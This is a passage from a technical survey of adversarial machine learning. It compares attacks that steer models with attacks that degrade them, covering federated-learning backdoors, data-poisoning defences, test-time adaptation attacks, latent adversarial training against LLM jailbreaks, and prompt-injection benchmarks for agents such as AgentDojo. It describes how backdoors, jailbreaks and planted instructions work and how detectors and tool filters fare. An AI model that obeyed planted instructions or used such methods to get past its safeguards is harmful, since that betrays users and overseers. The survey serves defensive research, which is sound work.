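Krum did poorly against untargeted attacks partly because two of those eight attacks exploit weaknesses in Krum, and one of the two searches for a harmful update that Krum will select. Krum also does worse when clients hold different data. In one CIFAR-10 setting, its accuracy under targeted attack fell from 72.6% with similar data to 44.6% with differing data.

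The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attacker's goal from that of the attacker's method. All the untargeted attackers sent false updates, whereas all the targeted ones started by poisoning their data, although some then manipulated the updates too. Krum may have done better against the targeted group because of their methods rather than their goal. A fair test would include targeted and untargeted attackers who use the same methods.

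In smaller studies, median-type rules are consistently weak against backdoors, but the results for Krum and FLTrust conflict. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), with 40% of clients malicious, only Krum and the paper's own method greatly reduced backdoor success while keeping accuracy high, and both also withstood an untargeted attack. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors only, found Krum reliable against attackers who take part in many rounds but not against those who strike once with greatly enlarged updates, because these updates lie close to one another and Krum treats them as the honest group. In systems that detect network intrusions, *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) found that Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust all failed to stop strong backdoors. FLTrust's lead on accuracy looks more secure, since it was the only defence that withstood a new untargeted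 attack in *XFED* (2026).

### Do backdoors really leave accuracy alone?

Attacks that steer a model often reduce its overall accuracy much less than attacks that degrade it. Averaged over all defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy of 71.2% without an attack and 50.3% when malicious clients sent random noise. Under BadNets, the standard backdoor attack, accuracy was still 69.7%, although the trigger worked 74.2% of the time. Accuracy also stayed at 70.1% under ALIE, an untargeted attack, but that attack failed because its aim was to lower accuracy.

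Cruder backdoors are easier to notice. Model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges an update until it overwrites the shared model, lowered average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 69.9%. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studied a setting in which the parties hold different information about the same people. It also found that backdoors can reduce accuracy, and that they succeed less often than their inventors reported.

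Backdoors may be harder to hide in realistic conditions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that many experiments let malicious clients take part in every round. If the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each time, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. The researchers tested six backdoor attacks with random selection, at most 10% malicious clients, and clients that differed in data, computing power and connections. Even with no defence in place, the attacks became much less consistent. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate only at a setting where accuracy collapsed. On hospital records, another kept working with little loss of accuracy. An accuracy check is therefore worth having, but a model that passes it may still contain a backdoor.

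### Re-running the backdoor defences

Outside federated learning, designers have many backdoor defences but little reliable evidence about them. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on such defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% were tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

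The same researchers then re-ran 16 defences against five attacks, on four network designs and three datasets. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and also tested each defence without poisoning. The table gives average results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, each with one of 100 labels.

| Defence | Approach | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 20% poisoned |
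|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Removes outlying training images | 41.4% | 95.3% | 69.1% | 46.5% |
| Scale-Up | Flags suspicious inputs during use | 48.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 55.5% |
| Metasift | Picks out a clean subset of the data | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| I-BAU | Searches for trigger-like changes and trains them away | 24.6% | 26.2% | 39.6% | 38.2% |
| NAD | Retrains on clean data with a second network as a guide | 32.0% | 25.0% | 68.3% | 62.1% |
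| PDB | Plants the designer's own backdoor to override the attacker's | 34.3% | 20.7% | 71.6% | 60.5% |

The two filters, Spectral Signatures and Scale-Up, did much worse as the share of poisoned data grew. NAD and PDB appear to improve, but the mix of attacks also changed. One of the five attacks, Narcissus, keeps every label correct, so it can poison only images that already have the target label. These make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the results at 20% poisoning can't include Narcissus, which was among the hardest attacks to stop.

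The defences lowered accuracy even when the training data was not poisoned. BadExpert, which barely reduced attack success, left unpoisoned classifiers with 82.4% accuracy, so the undefended classifiers probably scored at least that well. All six defences in the table scored more than ten percentage points below BadExpert. Metasift's low attack success rate at 0.5% is little evidence of security, because a classifier that is right 12.6% of the time has few correct answers left to corrupt.

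The defences' performance also depended on the type of trigger. NAD and PDB cut the success of simple, localised triggers on CIFAR-100 to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, the defences that reduced the attack's success the most also reduced accuracy to single digits. The trigger-reconstruction methods, which the researchers tested separately, could detect BadNets but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

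The ranking changed again with the dataset. PDB was the best defence on MNIST, with about 99% accuracy and less than 10% attack success, but it did not finish running on ImageNet. Metasift, which had ruined the CIFAR-100 classifiers, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with accuracy between 66% and 80% and attack success of at most 1%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout and acknowledge that tuning might have improved some results. But an operator who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists would find it hard to tune a defence against it. Across ten repeats of one experiment, accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

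### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can also hide large differences between the examples an attacker might choose. Xu, Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine other labels. They ran each of these 900 attacks eight times, with the attacker controlling 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

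To predict which examples are vulnerable, the researchers trained 100 clean models from different random starting points and checked each model's answers after each of 40 passes through the data. An example's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these answers that are correct for that example. Photographs that the models get right early and consistently should be harder to poison than those whose predicted label keeps changing. Among photographs of planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

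The attacker's chosen label matters as well. Attacks on photographs of birds succeeded 60% of the time for the hardest labels and 84% for the easiest. EPA can't capture this because it ignores the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure how far a clean model's parameters have to move, in a single step, before it gives the attacker's label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}.$$

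Here $w_c$ are the clean parameters and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on $x_t$ with the label $y_p$. A larger $\delta$ should mean a harder attack, and it generally did, with exceptions such as horses.

EPA is better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary examples. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.144 for the main attack and −0.511 for another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, the relationship sometimes reversed. In one test, attacks succeeded on 65.6% of high-EPA images and 25.0% of low-EPA ones. The researchers suspect that the models had too few images per label to learn from.

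They recommend testing attacks on the hardest examples, which shows how much an attacker can do when the target is fixed. A defence also needs testing on the easiest examples, because some attackers can choose their target. A designer could also use EPA to decide which examples to protect first, which makes not knowing the target less of a problem. But this works only for examples the designer has in advance, and the inputs to a deployed system are mostly new.

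### Models that keep learning during use

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself on each batch of unlabelled inputs, for example to cope with fog that was missing from its training images. If several users share the model, an attacker's inputs can change its answers to other users' inputs in the same batch. The attacker needs no access to the original training data.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, compare untargeted attacks with two kinds of steering. A class-wise attacker pushes all images of one class toward a chosen label. A sample-wise attacker redirects only images that contain a trigger, much like a backdoor that lasts for one batch. The operator can't measure accuracy without the correct labels, but can track how often the model predicts each label. A class-wise attack makes the target label suspiciously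 common, which a sample-wise attack can avoid.

The attackers in the experiments knew the original model but not how it adapts, and could change each pixel of their own images by up to 16/255. They optimised these changes to steer the model's answers on triggered images while leaving its answers on other images unchanged. These two aims conflicted at 99.9% of steps. In one test, the attack succeeded 37.65% of the time when both aims had equal weight and 91.03% of the time when the update rule prioritised steering. Across three datasets, two triggers and five adaptation methods, the success rate was between 67% and 97%.

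On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the attack shifted the overall distribution of labels about a fifth as much as a class-wise attack did. But it changed the model's confidence, and how consistently the model labelled altered copies of the same image, about as much as an attack that ignored stealth. An operator who tracks these two measures might still notice something.

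Defences that discard inputs with uncertain predictions failed because the model's predictions were even more certain for the attacker's images than for ordinary ones. When batch averages were replaced with medians, the same idea as in federated learning, about 80% of attacks still succeeded. Averaging the model's parameters over time, which limits the influence of any single batch, reduced the success rate to about 13%. It rose again to about 41% when the attackers blurred, cropped and flipped their images to make the effect more consistent.

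## What does the comparison look like for language models and the agents built on them?

Training a language model against a specified bad answer has protected it from steering better than training it against any departure from a good answer. A 2026 method that uses no fixed target does better than both. For agents that read untrusted text, some defences that stop an attacker from taking control also stop the agent from finishing its user's work, which helps an attacker who only wants to degrade the agent.

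Degrading a language model can mean making it give wrong answers, gibberish or needless refusals. Steering takes two main forms. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. This doesn't necessarily degrade the model, because the forbidden answer may be fluent and correct. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads the text carries them out, perhaps by sending the attacker money.

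### Perturbing the model's internal activity

An attacker can change a pixel by 4/255 but can't change a word by a small fraction, which makes ordinary adversarial training awkward for text. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Let $f$ be the layers before the perturbation $\delta$ and $g$ the layers after it. For a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$ and a bad answer $\tilde y$, the simulated attacker solves one of these problems:

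$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

These are the formulas for image attacks, with activations in place of pixels. In both versions, the designer then adjusts the model to give the good answer $y$ despite the perturbation.

Suppose $x$ asks for help with a crime, $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde y$ is a helpful reply. The untargeted attacker succeeds if the model writes gibberish, while the targeted attacker succeeds only if the model starts to help.

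Ordinary users can't alter a model's activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) points out that the perturbation applied to them during training stands in for any prompt that might have a similar effect, so the designer doesn't need examples of such prompts.

Untargeted latent adversarial training suits designers who can't foresee how the model will fail. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses it against a form of degradation that needs no attacker, where a model gives worse answers when a question is reworded. The targeted version often includes the untargeted one. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latent adversarial training as a baseline, the simulated attacker pushes the model away from the good answer and towards the bad one by maximising the loss on the good answer minus the loss on the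 bad one.

### Which version protects better against jailbreaks?

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the targeted version as a defence against jailbreaks. They added it to refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and perturbed four layers at once in two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. To keep the models useful, they also trained them on ordinary conversations or penalised changes in the models' responses to those conversations.

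They tested the models with direct harmful requests and five published jailbreak methods and trained each defence three times with different random seeds. An appendix compares the targeted and untargeted versions on Llama 3. The table gives the share of attempts that an automatic grader judged successful and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With untargeted latent attacks | With targeted latent attacks |
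|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 61.3% |

The two versions did about equally well against direct requests, AutoPrompt and many-shot attacks. Against prefilling and GCG, the untargeted version did much worse than the targeted one, and worse than refusal training alone.

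As with the adversarially trained robot arms, a likely reason is that the model had less training in resisting attacks that push it towards what a steering attacker wants, here a helpful reply. But the targeted version also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points, while the untargeted version barely changed it. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the attacks used in each version, and a fairer test would strengthen the untargeted attacks until both versions lowered the MMLU score equally.

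The smallest differences in the table mean little. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from a manual check that, in some cases, most of the attacks counted as successful were false positives.

Targeted latent training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, whereas R2D2, an older defence that trains the model on attack prompts, took 6,558 times as much. On Llama 2, targeted latent training still did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

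Chatbot designers have an advantage over control-agent designers because they know roughly what to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, could collect harmful requests and write a harmful answer to each.

A defence can help even when its designer has only a vague idea of the attack. The same researchers took five models that others had backdoored to answer harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared. They trained the models against general examples of harmful text, without using the phrases or the models' own backdoored answers. In one model, the safety score on prompts with the secret phrase rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 when latent attacks were added to the training.

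### Training without a fixed target

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that training against a simulated attacker who always pushes towards one fixed reply teaches the model to resist only that style of misbehaviour. Real jailbreaks can produce compliance as role-play, as computer code or in another language.

Their simulated attacker has no bad answer to aim for. It looks for a set of perturbations that change the model's internal activity a lot, and in different ways:

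1. Add each of $K$ perturbations to an early layer while the model reads a batch of harmful requests.
2. For each perturbation, measure the average change $c_k$ that it causes in a later layer.
3. Adjust the perturbations to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$.
4. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests under every perturbation, and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

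The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it increases with both the size of the changes and the variety of their directions. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a norm of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2.

The table compares this method with targeted latent training and with DAT, a more recent targeted method and the best of the four older defences in the study. The first number in each cell is the average harmfulness score over seven jailbreak methods, calculated from the published results. The second is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

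| Model | No added defence | Targeted | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 / 5.6% | 10.2 / 21.5% | 8.7 / 15.4% | 4.1 / 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 / 10.0% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 6.3 / 27.4% | 4.2 / 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 / 1.2% | 12.7 / 4.7% | 10.9 / 3.3% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

The target-free method resisted jailbreaks best on all three models, with the largest gains against a jailbreak that disguises requests as code. Every defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Targeted training raised the share of harmless requests refused from 10.0% to 38.4% on Llama 3, so protecting the model against steering also degraded it in a way that a test of general knowledge wouldn't detect.

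These results don't contradict the 2024 comparison, because the new method differs from ordinary untargeted training, which pushes away from the good answer in whatever direction works best. Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't test that version.

They also didn't separate the effect of having no target from the effect of using varied perturbations. In a further test on Qwen2.5, 64 dissimilar target-free perturbations worked as well as the full set of 512, and both sets beat a single targeted perturbation. A simulated attacker with 64 different bad answers to aim for might have done equally well. The method also doesn't solve the problem of a completely unknown goal, because the designer still uses a list of harmful requests.

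### Measuring both goals in an agent

Agents that read untrusted text raise that problem again, since an attacker might want any action that the agent's tools allow. Most of this research uses the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent handles simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings or workplace messages for a user. The first version combines 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. A program checks the final state of the accounts and messages to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* avoids using a language model as the judge because planted instructions might fool it too.

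AgentDojo has three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks, which is its clean performance.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the remainder as the "untargeted attack success rate".
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

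The table shows four of the models in the original tests, all from 2024 or earlier, facing the same fixed attack.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models were about equally useful under attack, but the attacker steered GPT-4o more than four times as often as Claude 3 Opus. Command R+ looks the safest of the four, but it completed only a quarter of its users' tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they try to follow them.

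Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as completing the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". On that definition, every successful steering attack also counts as a degradation, as it does for a classifier. But *SecOPD* (2026) notes that the measures are not mutually exclusive, so an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Steering can then leave the agent's usefulness intact, as when the attacker sends a vehicle past a shop without lowering its reward.

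Some of the lost usefulness comes from the benchmark. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the planted text sometimes overwrites information that the task needs. If the planted text replaces the contents of a bill, the agent can't pay the bill even if it resists the attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues also planted text meant only to make the agent stop working. It disrupted the agent no more often than the steering attack did. This resembles the earlier finding for control agents that an attacker with a target can do more damage than one without.

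### Defences that stop the attacker and the user

The clearest conflict between the two goals comes from detectors, which scan what the agent reads for planted instructions. The detector in the original AgentDojo tests stopped the agent whenever it flagged something. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attacker's goal reached | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.1% |
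| Detector | 8% | 21.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 27.8% | 67.3% |
| Tool filter | 7.5% | 56.3% |

The detector cut the attacker's success by more than four-fifths, but the agent then failed at the user's task in 79% of cases, up from 50%. The detector would therefore hinder an attacker trying to steer the agent but help one trying to degrade it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports the same pattern for a later version of GPT-4o. Adding a detector lowered its utility under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%, while repeating the user's request instead raised it to 69.9%.

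Newer guards show that this isn't inevitable. *CT0* (2026) tests several on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two attacks on each:

- With no guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs, and the agent completed 23 of 32 tasks when nobody attacked.
- A "System 1" guard cut the attacker's successes to 4 but also cut the completed tasks to 13.
- A "System 2" guard cut the attacker's successes to 2 and left 22 tasks completed.
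- A fixed text-matching rule stopped every attack, but the agent completed the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without the rule.

An evaluation that measured only the attacker's success would have ranked the text-matching rule first.

A filter that removes the planted text instead of stopping the agent could protect both goals, as long as it rarely makes mistakes. *PromptArmor* (2025), which proposes such a filter, therefore adds to AgentDojo's measures how often the filter flags clean text, which hurts the user, and how often it misses a planted instruction, which helps the attacker. Good results may also depend on the attack staying the same. PIGuard, a detector, stopped every fixed attack on one agent but let through 28.0% of the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026).

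### Restricting what the agent may do

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a tool filter restricts which tools the agent may use. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the agent gets the tool that reads email but not the one that sends it. The designer doesn't need to guess the attacker's goal, because the restriction depends only on the user's request. This is a partial version of the guarantee described earlier that false observations can't change what an agent does.

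The guarantee is partial because the attacker can still steer the agent within the permitted tools. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough for the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack that even stricter isolation wouldn't prevent. A user asks for a hotel recommendation, and planted text leads the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent uses only permitted tools, and the user may never notice.

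Later tests differ on whether the tool filter reduces benign utility. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, finds that the filter limits the attacker to a 6.5% success rate without reducing benign utility. In *NOMOS* (2026), it cut the attacker's success rate from 46.5% to 11.8% but lowered benign utility by 20.8 percentage points, to 58.3%, because it removed tools that the tasks needed. The tests in *NOMOS* appear to cover only the banking tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

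The alternative in *NOMOS* checks each action against a written policy. It reduced benign utility by 8.3 points, and *NOMOS* recommends it to operators who can't tolerate any successful injection. Repeating the user's request barely reduced benign utility but let 31.9% of injections succeed, so operators who can tolerate that rate might prefer it.

Shavit's own defence also checks every action. A language model first turns the user's request into a plan that lists the permitted tools, sometimes their order, and any values the request fixes, such as a named recipient. Ordinary code then compares each action with the plan. In one case, a user asked who else was coming to an event. The plan allowed only calendar and contact searches, so the code blocked the agent when it followed planted instructions to send an email.

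The full version reduced the attacker's success rate from 45.7% to 3.3% but raised an alarm on 40% of unattacked tasks. Shavit then let the agent look up the user's own data without checks and dropped the rules about order. This version blocked only 8.8% of unattacked tasks, and the attacker's success rate was 4.3%. It still raised milder alarms on others, so Shavit had a second model review the alarms. This reviewer saw the agent's actions but not what the tools had returned, so an attacker's text could reach it only if the agent had copied that text into an action. The reviewer cleared 22–25% of the false alarms and none of the genuine ones.

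These figures come from recorded runs of an old version of GPT-4o, and they assume that a blocked agent wouldn't have found another way to do what the attacker wanted. When Shavit ran a small live test with a current agent, none of the attacks succeeded even without the defence, so AgentDojo's original attacks may now be too weak to show whether a defence helps a current model.

Restrictions also depend on the user saying clearly what they want. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open, and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said instead of naming an action. In that case, the designer has no independent description of the right behaviour to compare with the agent's actions.

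### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Designers can also train the model itself. SecAlign, for example, fine-tunes a model to prefer legitimate instructions to planted ones, as *AgentArmor* (2025) explains. Training can improve both measures at once. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), extra training on examples raised the utility under attack of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 31.8% on AgentDojo's easiest tasks and cut the attacker's success rate from 4.2% to 0.9%. A further round of preference training cut that rate to zero but lowered utility to 28.2%. The attacker rarely succeeded even before the extra training, so these results are weak evidence about how well the method resists steering.

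Training can damage a model in ways that an agent benchmark won't show. *SecOPD*, which presents another training defence, examines 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved and the defended model got wrong. In 20 of them, the defended model's final answer switched to an unrelated problem. Only 4 were reasoning errors, and most of the rest were incomplete or badly formatted answers.

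### An exact string or a kind of behaviour?

With an image classifier, everyone agrees on whether the output was the attacker's label. A language model can express the same forbidden answer in countless ways, so the evaluator has to decide which outputs count. If $T$ is the set of outputs that count as a success for the attacker, and $x$ is the attacked input, the success rate is

$$\sum_{\hat y\in T} P(\hat y\mid x).$$

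Suppose a model has 1,000 ways to word a forbidden answer and gives each a probability of 0.05%. The attack succeeds 0.05% of the time if the target set $T$ contains only one of these wordings, and 50% of the time if it contains all of them. Adding every other bad output, including gibberish, makes the test untargeted and can only raise the rate. A model therefore looks most robust when the evaluator defines the target most narrowly.

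Even two graders checking for the same kind of behaviour can disagree widely. Sheshadri and colleagues scored their jailbreak tests with two automatic graders. For PAIR attacks on the original Llama 3, one put the success rate at 8.9% and the other at 54.0%. After targeted latent training, the rates were 3.3% and 9.3%. The training therefore helped by both measures, but the success rate fell by 5.6 percentage points on one and 44.7 on the other.

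AgentDojo's check is close to an exact-string match. The agent has to complete the attacker's goal with all the right details, so an attempt to send money to the wrong account doesn't count. One goal asks the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. No attack got GPT-4o to do both, so the recorded success rate is 0%, although the agent often did one of the two. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also reports a looser measure that counts attempts at the harmful action even when details are wrong or missing.

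The same choice affects training. A designer who trains against one fixed harmful reply may protect the model mainly against similar replies, which is the weakness that Chen, Wang and colleagues set out to fix. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a broader target. Its simulated attacker pushes the model to agree with statements that express undesirable personality traits, and the designer trains the model to keep disagreeing. This approach assumes that a model that keeps good traits will also refuse harmful requests that were not in its training.

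A low score on a strict target also may not show why the attack failed. *Render Before Reading* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacker's goal under its default instructions. In the records, it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details, so the zero partly reflected inaction. For the main experiments, the researchers instead told the agent that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification.

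## How is robustness to each kind of attack measured, and how do the measurements mislead?

Researchers measure robustness to degrading attacks by how much worse the system performs, and robustness to steering attacks by how often the attacker gets a chosen result. A good score on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Both scores also depend on the attack used in the test. An attack may fail because the defence worked or because the attacker searched badly, and the score is the same in either case.

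### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Share of all test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack | Which wrong label the attacker got |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal | Any damage short of that goal |
| Reward under attack | $J_R(\pi\circ\nu)$, the agent's return on its own task | What the agent does instead |
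| Regret | $J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi\circ\nu)$, the return the agent loses to the attack | Steering that costs the agent nothing |
| Attack reward | $J_{R_{\text{tgt}}}(\pi\circ\nu)$, the agent's return on the attacker's task | What the agent would have earned there anyway |
| Certified bound | A proven limit on one kind of harm within a stated budget | Other harms and larger budgets |

Robust accuracy and attack success rate often have different denominators. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) follows a common convention of measuring robust accuracy over all test images, but attack success rate over only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. One of the paper's classifiers labelled 84.22% of images correctly without an attack and 49.43% with one. The attack therefore caused it to mislabel another 34.79% of all images,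 but the attack success rate was 34.79/84.22, or 41.31%.

Both figures also depend heavily on the attack budget. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, attacked an undefended classifier of handwritten digits, which kept an accuracy of 93.90% at a budget of 0.05 and 0.41% at a budget of 0.30. An alternative is to measure the smallest change that works, averaged over the test images:

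$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} \|x'-x\|\right].$$

Here $A_{x,y}$ is the set of altered images that count as a success for the attacker. For an untargeted attack, it contains every image that gets a wrong label, and for a targeted attack, only those that get the label $t$.

Regret can be negative even when an attack fully succeeds. In tests where attackers made walking robots move faster than their designers intended, the undefended Ant's regret was −1,654.

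Attack reward and attack success can also rank the same results differently, because an agent can earn reward for partial progress. In Yamabe and colleagues' robot-arm tests, the best attack on an undefended arm earned a reward of 3,031 for opening a tap and 2,043 for locking a door. But the attackers opened the tap in 12% of episodes and locked the door in 50%.

### Two reference points for attack reward

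An attack reward of 1,789 means little until we know how much the attacker could have earned and how much the agent would have earned without a skilled attacker. The normalised gain uses both reference points:

$$g=\frac{J_{R_{\text{tgt}}}(\pi\circ\nu)-b}{J_{R_{\text{tgt}}}(\pi_{\text{tgt}})-b}.$$

The upper reference point, $J_{R_{\text{tgt}}}(\pi_{\text{tgt}})$, is the target policy's reward on the attacker's task. The lower one, $b$, is the agent's reward on that task with no attack or under random noise. A gain of 0 means that the attack did not raise the agent's reward above $b$, and a gain of 1 means that the agent did the attacker's task as well as the target policy does.

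For example, the best attack on the TDRT arm earned 1,789 for closing a tap. The target policy earns 4,754, so the attacker seems to have got 38% of the way. But random noise earned 1,297, so the normalised gain is

$$\frac{1{,}789-1{,}297}{4{,}754-1{,}297}=\frac{492}{3{,}457}\approx 14\%.$$

The next table applies the formula to more of Yamabe and colleagues' results. The lower reference point is random noise for the arms and no attack for Ant.

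| Agent and attacker's task | Lower reference | Attack reward | Target policy | Attack reward ÷ target | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended arm, close tap | 897 | 3,409 | 4,754 | 72% | 65% |
| TDRT arm, close tap | 1,297 | 1,789 | 4,754 | 38% | 14% |
| TDRT arm, press handle | 702 | 4,067 | 4,546 | 89% | 88% |
| Undefended Ant, run faster | 3,027 | 4,681 | 4,574 | 102% | 107% |
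| TDRT Ant, run faster | 2,944 | 3,425 | 4,574 | 75% | 30% |

In their charts for the walking robots, Yamabe and colleagues divide reward by the target policy's reward alone. On that scale, the TDRT Ant scores 75% under attack, but it would score 64% without an attack. The undefended Ant exceeds 100% because the attacker was maximising reward directly and did better than the target policy.

The choice of lower reference point matters when an agent is unstable. Suppose an agent earns 100 on the attacker's task without an attack, 2,500 under random noise and 2,800 under the best attack, and the target policy earns 4,900. The best attack closes 56% of the gap to the target policy if the gap is measured from no attack, but only 12.5% if it is measured from noise. An operator should care about the 56%, because it includes everything an attacker can cause, while the 12.5% covers only what a skilled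 attack adds to random noise. A defence that looks good only on the second figure may have made the agent so erratic that anyone can trigger the unwanted behaviour.

The formula also needs a competent target policy, because the normalised gain is meaningless when the target scores below random noise. In one of Yamabe and colleagues' tests, the attacker imitated a weak policy that scored only 803 at closing a window. The attack scored 777, an almost perfect imitation, but random noise scores 947.

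### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Hummel and colleagues' classifier had an accuracy of 60.20% under the one-step fast gradient sign method and 32.47% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, both at a budget of 0.15. An evaluator who tried only the one-step attack would have thought the classifier nearly twice as robust.

Some defences make even a long search for adversarial inputs fail, although those inputs still exist. In gradient masking, the gradient vanishes or points in a useless direction, so an attacker who follows it finds nothing. Simply rounding the input can cause this. Hummel and colleagues rounded each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification, which raised accuracy on the attacked images from 32.47% to 46.56%. They had made those images without taking the rounding into account. If an attacker tried to include it, the gradient would be zero almost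 everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged.

There is a simple way round this. The attacker applies the rounding when running the classifier, but ignores it when computing the gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide from 2019, recommends this for any processing step that leaves its input roughly unchanged. It also lists checks that can expose a failing attack:

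- Remove the limit on the budget. The attack should then always succeed. If every pixel can change by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- Double the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the original search was too short.
- Try attacks that don't use the gradient, and attacks built on an undefended copy of the model. If these succeed on images where the gradient search failed, the gradient is probably misleading.
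- Try random changes, with a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images.

The last check would have caught the failed imitation attack on the SA-PPO arm, because that attack earned far less than random noise. But the guide warns that a useless defence can pass every check on the list.

### Attacks that don't plan ahead

Steering an agent usually takes a series of coordinated false observations. At each moment, a step-by-step attack instead picks the false observation that brings the agent's next action closest to the target policy's. Suppose an attacker wants a vehicle to turn right, but no permitted false observation makes it do so from the left lane. The step-by-step attacker gets as close to a right turn as possible and fails. An attacker who plans would first move the vehicle into the right lane, even though the target policy wouldn't have changed lanes at that moment.

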